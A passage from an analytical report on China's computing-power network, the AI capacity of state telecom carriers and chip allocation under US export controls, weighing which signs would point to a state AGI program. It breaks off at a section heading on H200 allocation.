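Shanghai's rules show how a data center joins the network. In *关于征集第一批算力生态合作伙伴的通知* (in Chinese), Shanghai's data bureau and communications regulator (2026) invited companies to apply by June 15, 2026. Owners of computing capacity had to promise to connect to the city's platforms, report the type and amount of their computing, and provide a stable service to local users, normally for at least a year. Under a parallel MIIT system, a national node issues identification codes that let computing resources enter the network and the market, according to *关于组织开展国家算力互联互通行业节点建设的通知* (in Chinese), from Shanghai's economy and informatization commission (2026). Common rules then cover trading and scheduling.

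Once connected, the center reports how much capacity is free. A customer describes a job, and the platform looks for a center that suits the job's urgency, budget and chip type. The customer's data then travel to the chosen center, which runs the job, measures the computing used and charges for it. Computing power doesn't travel as electricity does. A hospital in Hubei that sends scans to a distant data center uses the chips there for a few seconds, after which they are free for someone else.

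Many platforms do less than this. In *AI大模型跨域训练池化调度技术体系白皮书* (2025) (in Chinese), Purple Mountain Laboratories, a Nanjing research institute that works on the technology, described the most common type as a trading site that publishes prices and introduces buyers to sellers but cannot schedule anything. A more advanced type buys computing wholesale and sells it by the task. The institute's own goal was a system that automatically finds the best computing center, or several, without the customer needing to know where they are. In August 2025 it wrote that work on this had only just begun, and that China's AI computing was still "many small wells" rather than one large pool.

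### How much officials can see and how much they dispatch

In June 2026 the monitoring system at Pengcheng Laboratory in Shenzhen covered 1.37 million petaflops, about 72 percent of China's AI computing according to People's Daily. That share is consistent with the NDRC's national total of 1.882 million petaflops at the end of March, reported in *China to accelerate construction of computing power network* (Zhang, 2026). The total had grown two and a half times in a year, so keeping the share around 70 percent requires connecting new centers quickly.

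Monitoring alone doesn't give officials control of the chips. An official who can see that a center in Gansu is half empty still needs the owner's agreement, or the legal power to act without it, and software that works on the center's chips before running anything there. Deng Qing of Pengcheng Laboratory called monitoring the "eyes" of the network and a prerequisite for scheduling. Zhang Huawei, who manages the scheduling platform at the state carrier China Mobile, told People's Daily that it was still an open question whether China needs a unified scheduling authority and how the participants should share the proceeds. If a central authority were already directing the country's chips, Zhang would probably know, although he might not tell a newspaper.

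None of the official accounts from that summer gives a national figure for the computing that platforms actually dispatch, and CGTN acknowledges difficulties with scheduling across regions. *重庆市建设新型能源算力枢纽实施方案* (in Chinese), a plan from Chongqing's municipal government (2026), sets a target of 100,000 petaflops of schedulable AI computing by 2027, equal to about 5 percent of the national total in March 2026. That target covers capacity available for scheduling, much of which could sit unused or go to customers who rent directly from the owner. The most useful number to ask a platform for is the size of the largest single job it has placed, because a million small jobs could keep the network busy without bringing it any closer to training a frontier model.

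Dividing a training run's operations by the national total understates how long the run would take, because scattered chips can't work as one machine. The earlier example, a model with 50 billion active parameters, needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train. At the national total of 1.882 × 10²¹ operations per second, that would take about 3,200 seconds, or under an hour. In practice, a run of this kind takes weeks or months on one large cluster.

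### Why distant centers struggle to train one model

The simplest way to use several centers is to give each a full copy of the model and different training examples. After each step, every center has a gradient, a list of numbers indicating how to adjust each parameter. The centers average their gradients before the next step so that the copies stay identical. For a model with a trillion parameters and two bytes per number, each center has to send:

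10¹² parameters × 2 bytes × 8 bits = 16 × 10¹² bits, or 16 terabits

16 terabits ÷ 100 gigabits per second = 160 seconds

The technology site Tom's Hardware reports that China's long-distance test network carries 100 gigabits per second on each channel. If each training step took 20 seconds of computing and then 160 seconds to send the gradient over one channel, the chips would be working 11 percent of the time. Links of 800 gigabits per second, which MIIT wanted the industry to develop in 2023, would cut the transfer to 20 seconds and raise that to 50 percent. Combining many channels would raise it further, as would sending part of the gradient while the chips are still computing the rest, but each added center needs links of the same quality.

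A lab can also exchange results less often. If each center trains alone for 500 steps and then shares the total change in its parameters, the 160 seconds average 0.32 seconds per step, and the chips work more than 98 percent of the time. Google DeepMind published a method of this kind, DiLoCo, in 2023. In 2024 the American company Prime Intellect used a version of it to train a model with 10 billion parameters on computers on three continents. This shows that the method works over the internet, but the model was a hundredth of the size in the calculation, so it doesn't show that a frontier lab could rely on the method.

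The bandwidth calculation leaves out two drawbacks of infrequent exchange. The copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, so the averaged model may learn less from the same amount of data. Each center must also have enough chips to train the whole model at a reasonable speed alone. The method therefore works better for joining three or four large clusters than for combining hundreds of small ones, as China would need to do to use its scattered capacity.

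Mixing different kinds of chips makes the problem harder. They differ in speed, memory and communication software, so engineers have to divide the work unevenly or let the faster chips wait for the slower ones. Code for Nvidia's CUDA software doesn't run directly on Huawei's chips, which use a system called CANN. When Purple Mountain Laboratories added four Chinese BI150 cards to 24 Nvidia H20s in a single training run, the number of cards rose by 17 percent and the amount of text processed per second rose by about 11 percent. The result is respectable, but it involved only 28 cards and one pairing of chip types. The white paper also reports that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and two state carriers trained a model on mixed chips 1,500 kilometers apart, but it criticizes the industry for disclosing few details of such work.

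### Where the 98 percent figure comes from

Gizmodo reported that the Future Network Test Facility, an optical network spanning 40 Chinese cities, connects distant computing centers at 98 percent of the efficiency of a single center, a claim that made the network sound like a single machine. The figure came from 金 (2025), *我国信息通信领域首个国家重大科技基础设施投运* (in Chinese), a Science and Technology Daily report on the network's official opening in Nanjing on December 3, 2025. That article gave the distance as 2,000 kilometers and specified that both arrangements use the same amount of computing, but it did not say how many chips were involved.

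The figure probably comes from tests that Purple Mountain Laboratories had published four months earlier, which used the same distance and produced a figure of 97.95 percent. But Liu Yunjie, who led the facility's construction, said in December that each training step took about 16 seconds, while steps in the published comparison of one center with two took at least a minute, so he may have been referring to a later experiment.

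In the published tests, engineers trained a model with 101 billion parameters on 24 H20s, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. They first ran the model in one center, then split the same number of chips between two centers, which they labeled Qingyang and Hangzhou, with more than 2,000 kilometers of fiber between them.

| Test | Seconds per step, one center | Seconds per step, two centers | Efficiency |
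|---|---|---|---|
| Basic run, 30 examples per step | 60.7 | 68.4 | 88.75% |
| Same, sending data while computing | 60.7 | 64.4 | 94.26% |
| 128 examples per step | 210.4 | 214.8 | 97.95% |

The best result came from giving the chips more than four times as many examples in each step, which spread the link's delay over more work. This is legitimate, since labs use large batches, but the basic run lost more than a tenth of its speed with only 24 chips.

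These tests also avoided exchanging gradients over the long link. The engineers split the layers of a single copy of the model between the centers, so the link carried only the output of the last layer on one side and the corresponding corrections on the way back. If the model had the standard width for its type, that came to roughly 64 gigabits per step in the basic run, counting both directions. Exchanging the gradients of all 101 billion parameters would have taken about 1,600 gigabits each way. A frontier run on 100,000 chips would normally need many copies of the model, and the tests did not try to keep copies identical across centers.

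The tests are better evidence that the network can keep a connection steady. When the engineers added competing traffic to the link, a training step took 171.1 seconds. With capacity reserved for the training run, it took 70.2 seconds. A steady connection would be valuable to anyone who trains across two sites. The same facility also moved 72 terabytes of astronomical data in about 1.6 hours.

Purple Mountain Laboratories did not expect frontier labs to use its system. It called training general-purpose models across sites a "game for a few", and aimed its work at companies that adapt an existing model to their business with a few dozen chips over a few days. It said frontier labs would rather have all their chips in one building. If they had to use more than one site, it said, they would choose two or three with the same owner and the same chips, preferably in the same city, and connect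 them with dedicated fiber.

### The Zhengzhou cluster

Putting the chips in one place avoids most of these problems, and China has done that in Zhengzhou. The national supercomputing network's core node there began trial operation on February 5, 2026, with more than 30,000 Chinese-made AI chips, and had 60,000 by mid-April, according to the World Internet Conference (2026). ITA Beijing Office's *Newsletter Information and Communication Technology (ICT)* (2026), an Italian trade agency's digest, reports that the node reached 100,000 in July, making it the first cluster of that size built with domestic chips. The cluster appears to be the Dawning 8000, which Sugon showed at an AI conference in Shanghai that month, because China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026) describes that system in almost the same words.

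For a frontier training run, this site matters more than all the small centers in the monitoring system combined. American companies were building clusters of 100,000 chips in 2024, and Meituan trained its 1.6-trillion-parameter model on about half that number of Chinese chips. But Jiemian News' *From chips to systems* (2026) warns that a system with more cards may not do better on real work, and that very large configurations can demonstrate engineering skill without reflecting what customers need. It found that most Chinese "supernodes", groups of chips linked so tightly that they work almost as one, contained fewer than 100 cards.

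The cluster's declared users are scientists. China Daily's *China launches largest AI4S computing cluster with 60,000 chips* (2026) reports that it was the largest in China dedicated to "AI for science", including drug research. Chik, in the South China Morning Post, also describes it as a scientific research cluster, with chips made by Sugon. None of these accounts names a frontier lab as a customer. If hundreds of research groups each use a few hundred chips, Zhengzhou is a very large shared scientific facility and fails the test of aim.

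That could change without any new construction. The signs would be one user reserving most of the cluster for months, scientists losing time they had booked, or a lab crediting Zhengzhou in the technical report on a new general-purpose model. The credit would be weak evidence if the lab had paid for its time like any other customer. A secret user would be harder to detect, but research groups usually name the machines they used when they publish, so a sharp fall in papers crediting Zhengzhou would be worth investigating.

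### Idle centers and market forces

The network was meant in large part to sell computing that nobody was using. Tom's Hardware's *China is developing nation-spanning network to sell surplus data center compute power* relays a July 2025 Reuters investigation, which found many data centers idle or running at 20 to 30 percent of capacity. Their builders had counted on orders from government agencies and state companies, but fewer came than expected. Investors and local governments had scrapped more than 100 projects in 18 months, compared with 11 in 2023. The NDRC tightened its reviews and banned small computing projects funded by local governments, while MIIT worked with the three state carriers on a platform to sell the surplus.

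Cheng reports that by April 2026 officials were instead talking about a growing shortage of computing power. Use of AI models had grown more than a thousandfold in two years, to over 140 trillion tokens a day in March. Centers can sit idle during a shortage if their spare chips are too old, too few in one place or incompatible with the customer's software. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (2026), an official think tank, still listed mixed chips, network bottlenecks and poor matching of supply with demand among the industry's main problems that month in *智能算力服务研究报告* (in Chinese).

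A government with no AGI program would have good reasons to build this network whether chips are idle or scarce. When chips are idle, the network helps owners recover some of their costs, and when chips are scarce, it helps small firms find the few that are free. A government with an AGI program might build it too, but would gain little, because the idle capacity is mostly chips that a frontier lab would not want.

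In June 2026 an NDRC spokesperson said that market forces would play a "decisive role" in building the network. The statement alone is weak evidence, because the phrase has been standard in Chinese economic policy since 2013 and officials can repeat it without committing to anything. The investment plan is better evidence that the market will play a major role. Companies are expected to provide most of the 4 trillion yuan. They will want to use or sell the resulting capacity, and would invest less if they thought the state might take it.

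### Signs of a switch from scheduling to command

The mildest change to watch for would be a requirement that owners connect their clusters to the network. In Shanghai, owners apply to join, and the published notice doesn't mention those who stay out. A national order requiring every large cluster to report its load, including clusters that companies use only for their own models, would give officials a complete map of the country's AI chips. Such an order would also have an ordinary explanation, because the NDRC wants to know which centers are idle before it approves new ones. An order requiring owners to let the platform start jobs on their machines would be much harder to explain that way.

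Priority orders would appear in the queue rules. Purple Mountain Laboratories has already built the mechanism for them. In one of its tests, another customer took the chips a training job needed, so the system offered to remove lower-priority work and did so once the user agreed. When a job runs in several centers, the software waits until every center can free the chips, then clears them all at once. It does this by converting each center's priority ranks to a common scale. In the white paper's example, two of the three centers keep a rank above the common scale, so their owners can still put their own work first. A regulation that removed this top rank, or reserved it for a state project, would turn a booking system into a means of command. Emergency rules for earthquakes or epidemics might look similar, but they would name the emergency and expire.

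The strongest sign of a national AGI program would be the state commandeering private clusters, such as a large training cluster that Alibaba or ByteDance still wanted to use. The company might have to delay a model or rent chips elsewhere at short notice, and its cloud customers would notice canceled contracts. A state company buying a bankrupt data center would not count. Suppose, for illustration, that compulsory reporting has a 70 percent chance of occurring if there is a program and a 40 percent chance if there isn't, while the chances for commandeering are 30 percent and 1 percent. An observer who initially put the probability of a program at 5 percent would raise it to about 8 percent after seeing only a reporting order, or to about 61 percent after seeing only a seizure.

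A program might also bypass the national platform. If the engineers in Nanjing are right about what frontier labs want, the state would pick two or three of the largest clusters with the same type of chip, connect them with dedicated fiber and put them under one management system. Those clusters would just look full on the monitoring screens in Shenzhen. Outsiders would be more likely to notice the construction contracts for the fiber, or that several large clusters stopped taking new customers in the same month.

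## Judging compute hosted by state telecom carriers and central enterprises

The state might not need to take clusters from private companies, because it already owns computing through China's three big telecom carriers, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom. All three belong to central enterprises under SASAC. In June 2026 they had about 228,500 petaflops of AI computing together, about 12 percent of the national total reported for March. If a leading lab trained its models on a carrier's chips, it would in effect be renting them from the government. That could be a step toward a national AGI program or an ordinary lease, depending on the terms and on who else rents from the carrier.

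### Why telephone companies own AI data centers

The carriers were building data centers long before the AI boom. China Telecom began work on one south of Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, in 2011, and China Mobile later opened a very large site nearby, according to Sinocities' *Mapping China's inland data centers*. Land with a large power supply has since become more valuable. Caixin's *How a Windswept City in North China Became an AI Powerhouse* (2026) describes the industry's bottleneck moving from processors to storage and then to power. It also explains why so many centers are in remote places such as Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia, which has cheap energy and an average temperature of 4.3°C, and where data takes only 4 milliseconds to reach Beijing. A huge new data center in a distant western town is therefore normal and not a sign of secrecy.

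The carriers also own the long-distance fiber, so a customer can rent chips and a connection from the same company. As state companies they can borrow cheaply, but they have little need to. China Mobile had 232.8 billion yuan in cash and bank deposits at the end of 2025, according to Quartr's *China Mobile (941) Q4 2025 earnings summary* (2026). China Telecom had assets of 885 billion yuan in June 2026 and owed only about 8.5 billion, excluding leases and unpaid bills.

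The carriers have a strong reason to spend that money on AI because their older business is weakening. China Mobile's *2026 Interim Results* (2026) reports that communications revenue fell 5.7 percent in the first half of the year, partly because of a tax change, while computing revenue rose 14 percent. China Telecom's revenue growth slowed from 6.7 percent in 2023 to 0.1 percent in 2025, according to Caixin's *China Telecom to Boost AI Spending Amid Capex Cut and Slowing Growth* (2026).

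### Capacity and spending

The June capacities below come from China Mobile's interim results, China Telecom's *Announcement of Interim Results for the Six Months Ended 30 June 2026* (2026) and China Unicom's *2026 Interim Results Announcement* (2026). Most of the spending figures come from *China's Big Three Telcos Shift Spending Focus to Computing Power* (Ning, 2026). China Telecom and China Unicom each planned to spend about 35 percent of their capital budgets on computing, which gives the amounts in the last column.

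| Carrier | AI computing, end of 2025 (petaflops) | AI computing, June 2026 (petaflops) | Capital spending, 2025 (yuan) | Planned capital spending, 2026 (yuan) | Of which computing (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China Mobile | 92,500 | 112,700 | 150.9 billion | 136.6 billion | 37.8 billion |
| China Telecom | 46,000 | 70,800 | 80.4 billion | 73 billion | 25.6 billion |
| China Unicom | 45,000 | Over 45,000 | 54.2 billion | About 50 billion | 17.5 billion |

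The capacities are hard to compare. China Mobile's total includes chips that it rents from others. China Telecom's covers only its own chips, but the company also advertises 118,800 petaflops, which includes other owners' chips available through its scheduling platform. The same cluster could therefore appear in two companies' totals. China Mobile had reported 33,300 petaflops in mid-2025, according to TelecomLead's *China Mobile H1 2025 results* (2025). Much of the increase to 92,500 six months later may come from counting rented chips, so it isn't clear evidence of a crash program.

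Nvidia's H100 chip performs about one petaflop at the precision China Mobile uses for its total, so the three carriers' AI chips are equivalent to roughly 230,000 H100s, spread across sites all over the country. Epoch AI's *Data Centers* puts the largest American site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, at the equivalent of 1.475 million H100s, more than six times the carriers' combined total.

China's private technology companies also spend far more than the state carriers. The three carriers planned to put about 81 billion yuan into computing in 2026. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that ByteDance had set aside about 85 billion for AI processors alone, and it later raised its AI infrastructure plan for the year to about 200 billion, according to Data Centre Magazine's *Top 10* (2026). Alibaba and Tencent together invested roughly 120 billion in AI in a single quarter. The companies don't all define these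 categories the same way, but the gap is too wide for that to explain it. If Beijing were running an AGI program inside the carriers, the program would have less money than ByteDance plans to spend on AI infrastructure.

### What SASAC asks of central enterprises

On February 10, 2026, SASAC's chairman, Zhang Yuzhuo, told a meeting on the "AI+" special action that central enterprises should be key providers of AI computing infrastructure. The special action is SASAC's campaign to get state companies to develop and use AI. According to China Daily's *AI sector urged to better serve overall development* (2026), SASAC is asking central enterprises to invest more in computing, plan it together with electricity supply, and manage their data better. It also wants them to make breakthroughs in core technologies and large language models, turn research samples into industrial products, and find uses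 for AI in their main lines of business.

Other statements that year had a similar emphasis. In January a SASAC vice-chairman said the commission would draw up a dedicated AI strategy for 2026 to 2030 (Zhong, 2026, *Central SOEs key engines of 'AI Plus' industrial push*). In February central enterprises formed a robotics consortium under SASAC's guidance, with private companies and universities as members (People's Government of Hunan Province, 2026, *China's Central SOEs Launch Embodied Intelligence Consortium*).

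The February instruction lists language models as one goal among many, and the published account mentions neither AGI nor a lab that should get priority. It is weak evidence of a program, because a state that only wanted its companies to modernize would issue much the same instruction. But it affects how much the carriers build, because SASAC grades their work. China Telecom told its shareholders that the commission had given its cloud-computing research base an A. An executive whose career depends on such grades has a reason to add capacity before customers ask for it.

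### Who uses the capacity

Much of the demand comes from public services. China Telecom's *Announcement of Annual Results for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* (2026) reports that the company's government platforms operate in more than 250 cities, where they help with market regulation and city management. China Mobile runs a medical imaging service for nearly 1,900 hospitals. Services like these mostly run finished models or store records, and they rarely need thousands of chips for one job.

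Businesses rent capacity too. People's Posts and Telecommunications News' *Intelligent Computing Leadership, Computing Power Network Collaboration, and Green, Low-Carbon Development* (2025) names an AI research institute, a translation company and an electronics maker as users of the 300 servers China Telecom added to its Wuhan center in 2025. China Unicom's data-center customers include internet platforms and banks, analysts at Industrial Securities wrote that year. China Telecom has also led construction of a "computing power pool" for central enterprises. The company describes the pool as part of its work to spread AI among state companies, though the name suggests consolidation.

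The carriers also train their own models. China Telecom's AI arm, TeleAI, develops the Xingchen models, has gathered over 20 trillion tokens of training data and is working on a new generation with "ultra-large parameter counts". China Mobile's Jiutian family is more modest. In July 2026 the company advertised that a model with 35 billion parameters ranked second worldwide in the lightweight category, according to The Star's *China Mobile unveils massive AI infrastructure push* (2026). Moonshot's Kimi K3 has more than 80 times as many parameters.

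Of all the work in these data centers, Xingchen and Jiutian come closest to passing the control test, because the state owns their developers and could order a training run. China Telecom also has enough chips for a substantial one. The Wuhan expansion added 2,000 petaflops with 300 servers, or about 0.83 petaflops per chip if each server holds the usual eight. China Telecom has four clusters of 10,000 chips. If one of them had chips of that speed and used 40 percent of their capacity, the example from earlier sections, a run of 6 × 10²⁴ operations, would take:

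6 × 10²⁴ ÷ (10,000 × 0.83 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 1.8 million seconds, or about 21 days

The real time would be longer, because these clusters mix several kinds of chip. Still, a state carrier could train a good general-purpose model on its own. Such a model would fail the exclusivity test, since the carriers sell access to their competitors' models. China Telecom's platform offers 142 large models and China Unicom's offers more than 200.

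No public evidence places a private lab's frontier training run in a carrier's data center, and the largest known deals are for capacity outside the carriers. ByteDance ordered about 500 megawatts from Vnet, a private data-center company, according to sources cited in *Vnet is said to secure data centre deal with TikTok owner ByteDance* (Cao and Cai, 2026). DeepSeek plans to build its own 1-gigawatt center in Ulanqab and hopes to have part of it running by the end of 2027 or early 2028, according to *DeepSeek Plans 1GW Data Center in Inner Mongolia, China* (Oladimeji, 2026). Until then it has to find computing elsewhere, and outsiders don't know whether any comes from a carrier. China Mobile's and China Telecom's small stakes in DeepSeek don't settle this, since no reported term of the deal mentions hosting.

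The closest known link between a carrier and a leading lab is a data center that Alibaba and China Telecom launched in 2026 (Blackridge Research, *Alibaba and China Telecom Launch Data Center with 10,000 Zhenwu AI Chips*). Alibaba designs the Zhenwu chips, so this looks more like a chip supplier and a data center host finding customers together than a state company taking over a lab's computing.

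### Checking a tenancy

An observer can easily mistake a data center that runs a lab's models for one that rents compute to the lab. In February 2025, for example, China Daily's *Hohhot's three intelligent computing centers deploy DeepSeek* (2025) reported that China Mobile's center and two others could "provide DeepSeek with high-quality computing power services". A commercial directory, Data Center Map's *China Mobile Hohhot*, lists DeepSeek as a tenant. The listing is probably a misreading, because a data center can install one of DeepSeek's open-weight models and sell its output to hospitals and banks without DeepSeek renting anything there.

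The first thing to check is who owns the building and who owns the chips. Some tenants rent only space and power and bring their own machines. In that case, the state could cut the power but would need the tenant's engineers to run anything. If the carrier owns the chips, it can give them to someone else when the contract ends.

The next check is who uses the chips, which satellite pictures can't show. Epoch AI's directory lists owners and users separately. Its *Alibaba Zhangbei* (2026) lists Alibaba as only the "likely" user of a site where the company owns the chips. *Huawei Horinger* (2026) lists no user for a Huawei site near Hohhot with the equivalent of 81,000 H100s. That site would be more useful to a secret program than China Mobile's 6,700-petaflop center in Hohhot.

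Contract length matters most when the carrier owns the chips. A lab that rents them for six weeks is an ordinary customer, but if it can keep them for years, the arrangement is closer to an allocation. Long leases on buildings are weaker evidence, because any landlord wants to recover construction costs. A single tenant taking a whole cluster is also weak evidence by itself, since every large training run needs a whole cluster. It deserves more attention if the tenant pays well below the market price.

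The strongest evidence would be a carrier moving other customers out to make room for a lab. China Telecom says it uses 94 percent of its AI computing capacity. At the Wuhan rate, the idle 6 percent is only about 5,000 chips, probably spread across many sites, so a lab that suddenly needed 10,000 in one place would displace other customers. But China Telecom also added 24,800 petaflops in the first half of 2026, or about 30,000 chips at the same rate. The state could give all of a new cluster to one lab without displacing anyone, so an observer should also ask who gets new capacity and whether ordinary customers have to wait for it.

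### An emergency reserve or a rental business?

State ownership would help in a crisis, because Beijing could replace a carrier's executives and could probably free up a state-owned cluster faster than one belonging to ByteDance. The carriers are also making their computing easier to direct. In the first half of 2026, China Mobile set up an Office of Computing Power to plan and schedule all its capacity centrally. Up to 26 percent of China Unicom's 1.15 million server cabinets are empty. At the 2.5 kilowatts the company counts per cabinet, that leaves space and power for about 750 megawatts of servers, though the empty cabinets have no chips and are spread across many places.

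The reserve would be of limited use for frontier training, because most of China's AI computing belongs to others. Labs whose software runs on Nvidia's chips would also have to adapt it first, because Beijing bans foreign AI chips in state-funded data centers. Officials also seem interested in the private sites. *China Tightens Control Over AI Data Centers*, by Liu, cites two people who say officials have told Alibaba, ByteDance and other companies to build AI data centers where the authorities can see more of what happens in them, or wait longer for licenses. If a state wanted to command frontier computing, that pressure would matter more than anything it did with the carriers.

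Each of the known facts could be explained without a government rush to build AGI. A phone company looking for new income would also want a central scheduling office, and managers who build to please SASAC would be expected to end up with empty cabinets. Some facts are hard to explain unless the carriers are mainly running a business. All three planned to cut their total capital spending in 2026, and China Telecom is paying out 75 percent of its profit in dividends. Most of the dividends go to its state-owned parent, which could spend them on AI, but a government in a hurry to build AGI would more likely have told the company to keep the money and buy chips. The carriers also rent to banks, hospitals and carmakers, while the biggest known private orders go to other hosts. The judgment that the carriers are mainly running a business would have to change if one of them broke its contracts with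 paying customers at several large clusters to make room for one lab, because it would lose rent and damage its reputation.

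## Judging state allocation of chips, with export controls as the rival explanation

A government that is short of chips will ration them whether or not it wants AGI. Companies ration computing power too. Fortune (2024) reported that by mid-2024 Chinese technology firms were limiting the use of their own AI services because they lacked computing power, and the video app Kuaishou had to restrict how many people could use its service. When officials decide which chip designer gets factory capacity, or which company may import a processor, an observer should therefore consider shortage as an explanation before considering a national AGI program.

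American export controls caused much of China's chip shortage. Beijing has made it worse by blocking chips that Washington was willing to sell, and this is the most informative part of the record.

### American controls and Beijing's response

According to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, the United States banned exports to China of AI chips at least as capable as Nvidia's A100 in October 2022. Nvidia designed weaker chips for Chinese customers, and Washington tightened the limits in 2023. Nvidia could still export its H20 chip to China without a license until April 2025, when the Trump administration began requiring one. The administration reversed that decision in July. In December it announced that it would also allow exports of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power.

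*Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, reports that Washington eased its licensing policy for the H200 in January 2026 and approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. But on November 17 Nvidia's interim chief executive said the company had stopped shipping these chips to China. She didn't explain why or say whether the halt was permanent.

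Beijing had been discouraging purchases of Nvidia chips since 2025, citing security. When Washington approved the H200, Beijing required the NDRC, its economic planning agency, to approve every purchase, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*.

The latest American rule took effect on November 19, 2026, and concerns chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, wants to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the existing restrictions, according to its announcement, BIS (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains how the rule works. Suppliers need a license to send advanced chips to any data center that they know will provide more than 12 million units of processing performance to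 companies with headquarters in China. An H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the limit is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

That is far too few for a frontier training run. Data centers already above the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned buyers.

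Chinese labs had expected something like this. A week earlier, they were hurrying to secure computing capacity, according to The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026). *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), also in The Business Times, reports that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing.

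### What an Entity List entry does

Once a company is on the Entity List, suppliers in any country need a US license to send it goods, software or technology covered by US export rules, and officials usually refuse to grant one.

The Commerce Department added Zhipu to the Entity List in January 2025, saying that its research supported China's military modernization. Zhipu said the decision had no factual basis. The listing left Zhipu worse off than its Chinese rivals, because it needs a license even for the weakened Nvidia chips that they can buy without one. It could still use Chinese chips, and in January 2026 it released an image model trained entirely on Huawei's. It could also rent chips abroad, which companies had generally treated as legal because the customer never receives the chip. However, the November rule includes claims about past rentals that Morrison Foerster considers contestable.

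The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) attributes the delay of Zhipu's GLM-5.5 to both the new rule and OpenAI's and Anthropic's tighter barriers to distillation. The rule was only a week old at the time, so it can't explain much of the delay by itself.

Sugon, the server maker in the failed Hygon merger, was added to the US Entity List in 2019. It could no longer count on getting American processors for its machines, so it relied more on Hygon's. Sugon appears to have built the Zhengzhou cluster, which uses only Chinese-made chips. The company is partly state-owned and might have built that cluster without the American restrictions, but the restrictions left it with fewer alternatives.

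If Zhipu began training in Zhengzhou, American export controls could explain why a leading lab was using Chinese chips in a state-backed cluster. A lab that can't buy American chips has to look for Chinese ones, and few places in China have enough of them together for a large training run. An observer might therefore be wrong to count the lab, the chips and the cluster as three separate signs of a national program.

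### How short China is of chips

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, produced 800,000 of its Ascend chips in 2025 and will produce 1.5 million in 2026, compared with 5.9 million for Nvidia. Huawei's chips are also much weaker. Measured in H100 equivalents, its 2026 output is about 880,000 and Nvidia's is 23 million, so Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much computing power.

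Other estimates are lower. In McGuire's middle case, Huawei makes 400,000 chips in 2025 and a million in 2026. He used 800,000 for 2025 only as a generous assumption. The figures differ partly because nobody outside Huawei knows how much foreign material it had stockpiled. Epoch AI attributes about 430,000 of the 2026 chips to foreign memory that Huawei had stored or smuggled in, and expects that supply to run out during the year.

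Demand is harder to measure. TrendForce's *SMIC Reportedly Rations Output as China Faces Widening AI Chip Crunch* cites Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official, who believes China would fall short even if it made five times as many chips as analysts estimate. Khan worked on the export controls and has some interest in their success. But Huawei's rotating chairman, Xu Zhijun, also said in October 2026 that Ascend chips fell far short of domestic demand, according to Huxiu, and urged suppliers to work faster and produce more. Xu has an interest in describing demand as high, because Huawei sells the chips.

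Prices are better evidence than either man's opinion. A source in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) said that by the end of October a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China, about three times as much as a year earlier. Quoted prices for Huawei's newest training chip, the Ascend 950DT, rose 20 to 50 percent in two months, though Huxiu attributes this mainly to the cost of memory.

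### SMIC's factories and Huawei

The best-known report of state allocation concerns factory capacity. In *America's semiconductor restrictions are biting in China*, a Wall Street Journal investigation from November 2025, Wei, Ramkumar and Whelan (2025) reported that officials trying to put Huawei's needs first had begun intervening in how Semiconductor Manufacturing International (SMIC), China's largest contract chipmaker, distributed its output. The report relies on unnamed people, and its published details don't include how much capacity moved or who lost it.

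The report does not fit well with a forecast from two months earlier. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) expected SMIC to have more than enough capacity for Ascend chips by the end of 2025. They expected production to be limited instead by high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip, and Epoch AI agreed a year later. If memory was the limit, giving Huawei more of SMIC's capacity would have produced few extra finished chips. The forecast may have been too optimistic about SMIC, whose factories discard many faulty chips. Officials may also have wanted Huawei to stockpile processors while it waited for memory.

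The likely losers were other chip designers, such as Cambricon, whose chips ByteDance likes, because every Chinese AI chip company depends on SMIC, according to MERICS's *Domestic substitution in AI chips*. This is diversion, but from one chip supplier to another. Huawei sells Ascend chips to many customers, including labs that compete with each other, so favoring Huawei is very different from favoring one training run.

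Huawei also trains its own models, called Pangu, and could keep chips for them. Its data center near Hohhot, which has no listed user, has computing power equivalent to 81,000 H100s, or about 9 percent of what Huawei will produce in 2026. If Huawei's own sites began taking a third or half of its output while outside orders went unfilled, Huawei's priority at SMIC would look much more like support for a single lab.

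### Rules on which chips to use

The ban on foreign AI chips in state-funded data centers dates from the same month. Free Malaysia Today's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025), a Reuters story citing two unnamed sources, reports that regulators told projects less than 30 percent complete to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them. Regulators would judge more advanced projects case by case. Most Chinese data centers have received some state money, so the ban could apply widely, but the sources didn't know whether it was nationwide. It had already stopped a private company's project in the northwest that planned to use Nvidia chips.

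This rule would be odd for a state in a hurry to build AGI, because it keeps the best chips out of the data centers where the state has the most influence and leaves them to private companies. It makes more sense as a way to guarantee customers for Chinese chipmakers. MERICS describes another such measure, energy subsidies for data centers that use Chinese chips, which need more electricity for the same work.

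In May 2026 the NDRC reportedly called on developers to pair their models with domestic chips, and a list of approved processors followed in June. These measures affect which chips a lab uses, but not which lab gets them or what it trains. Pairing takes a lot of engineering, and some labs share the results. DeepSeek, for example, has released software that lets developers use the same code on Nvidia and Huawei chips, according to Huxiu. That helps DeepSeek's rivals move to Huawei too.

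### Who gets the H200s

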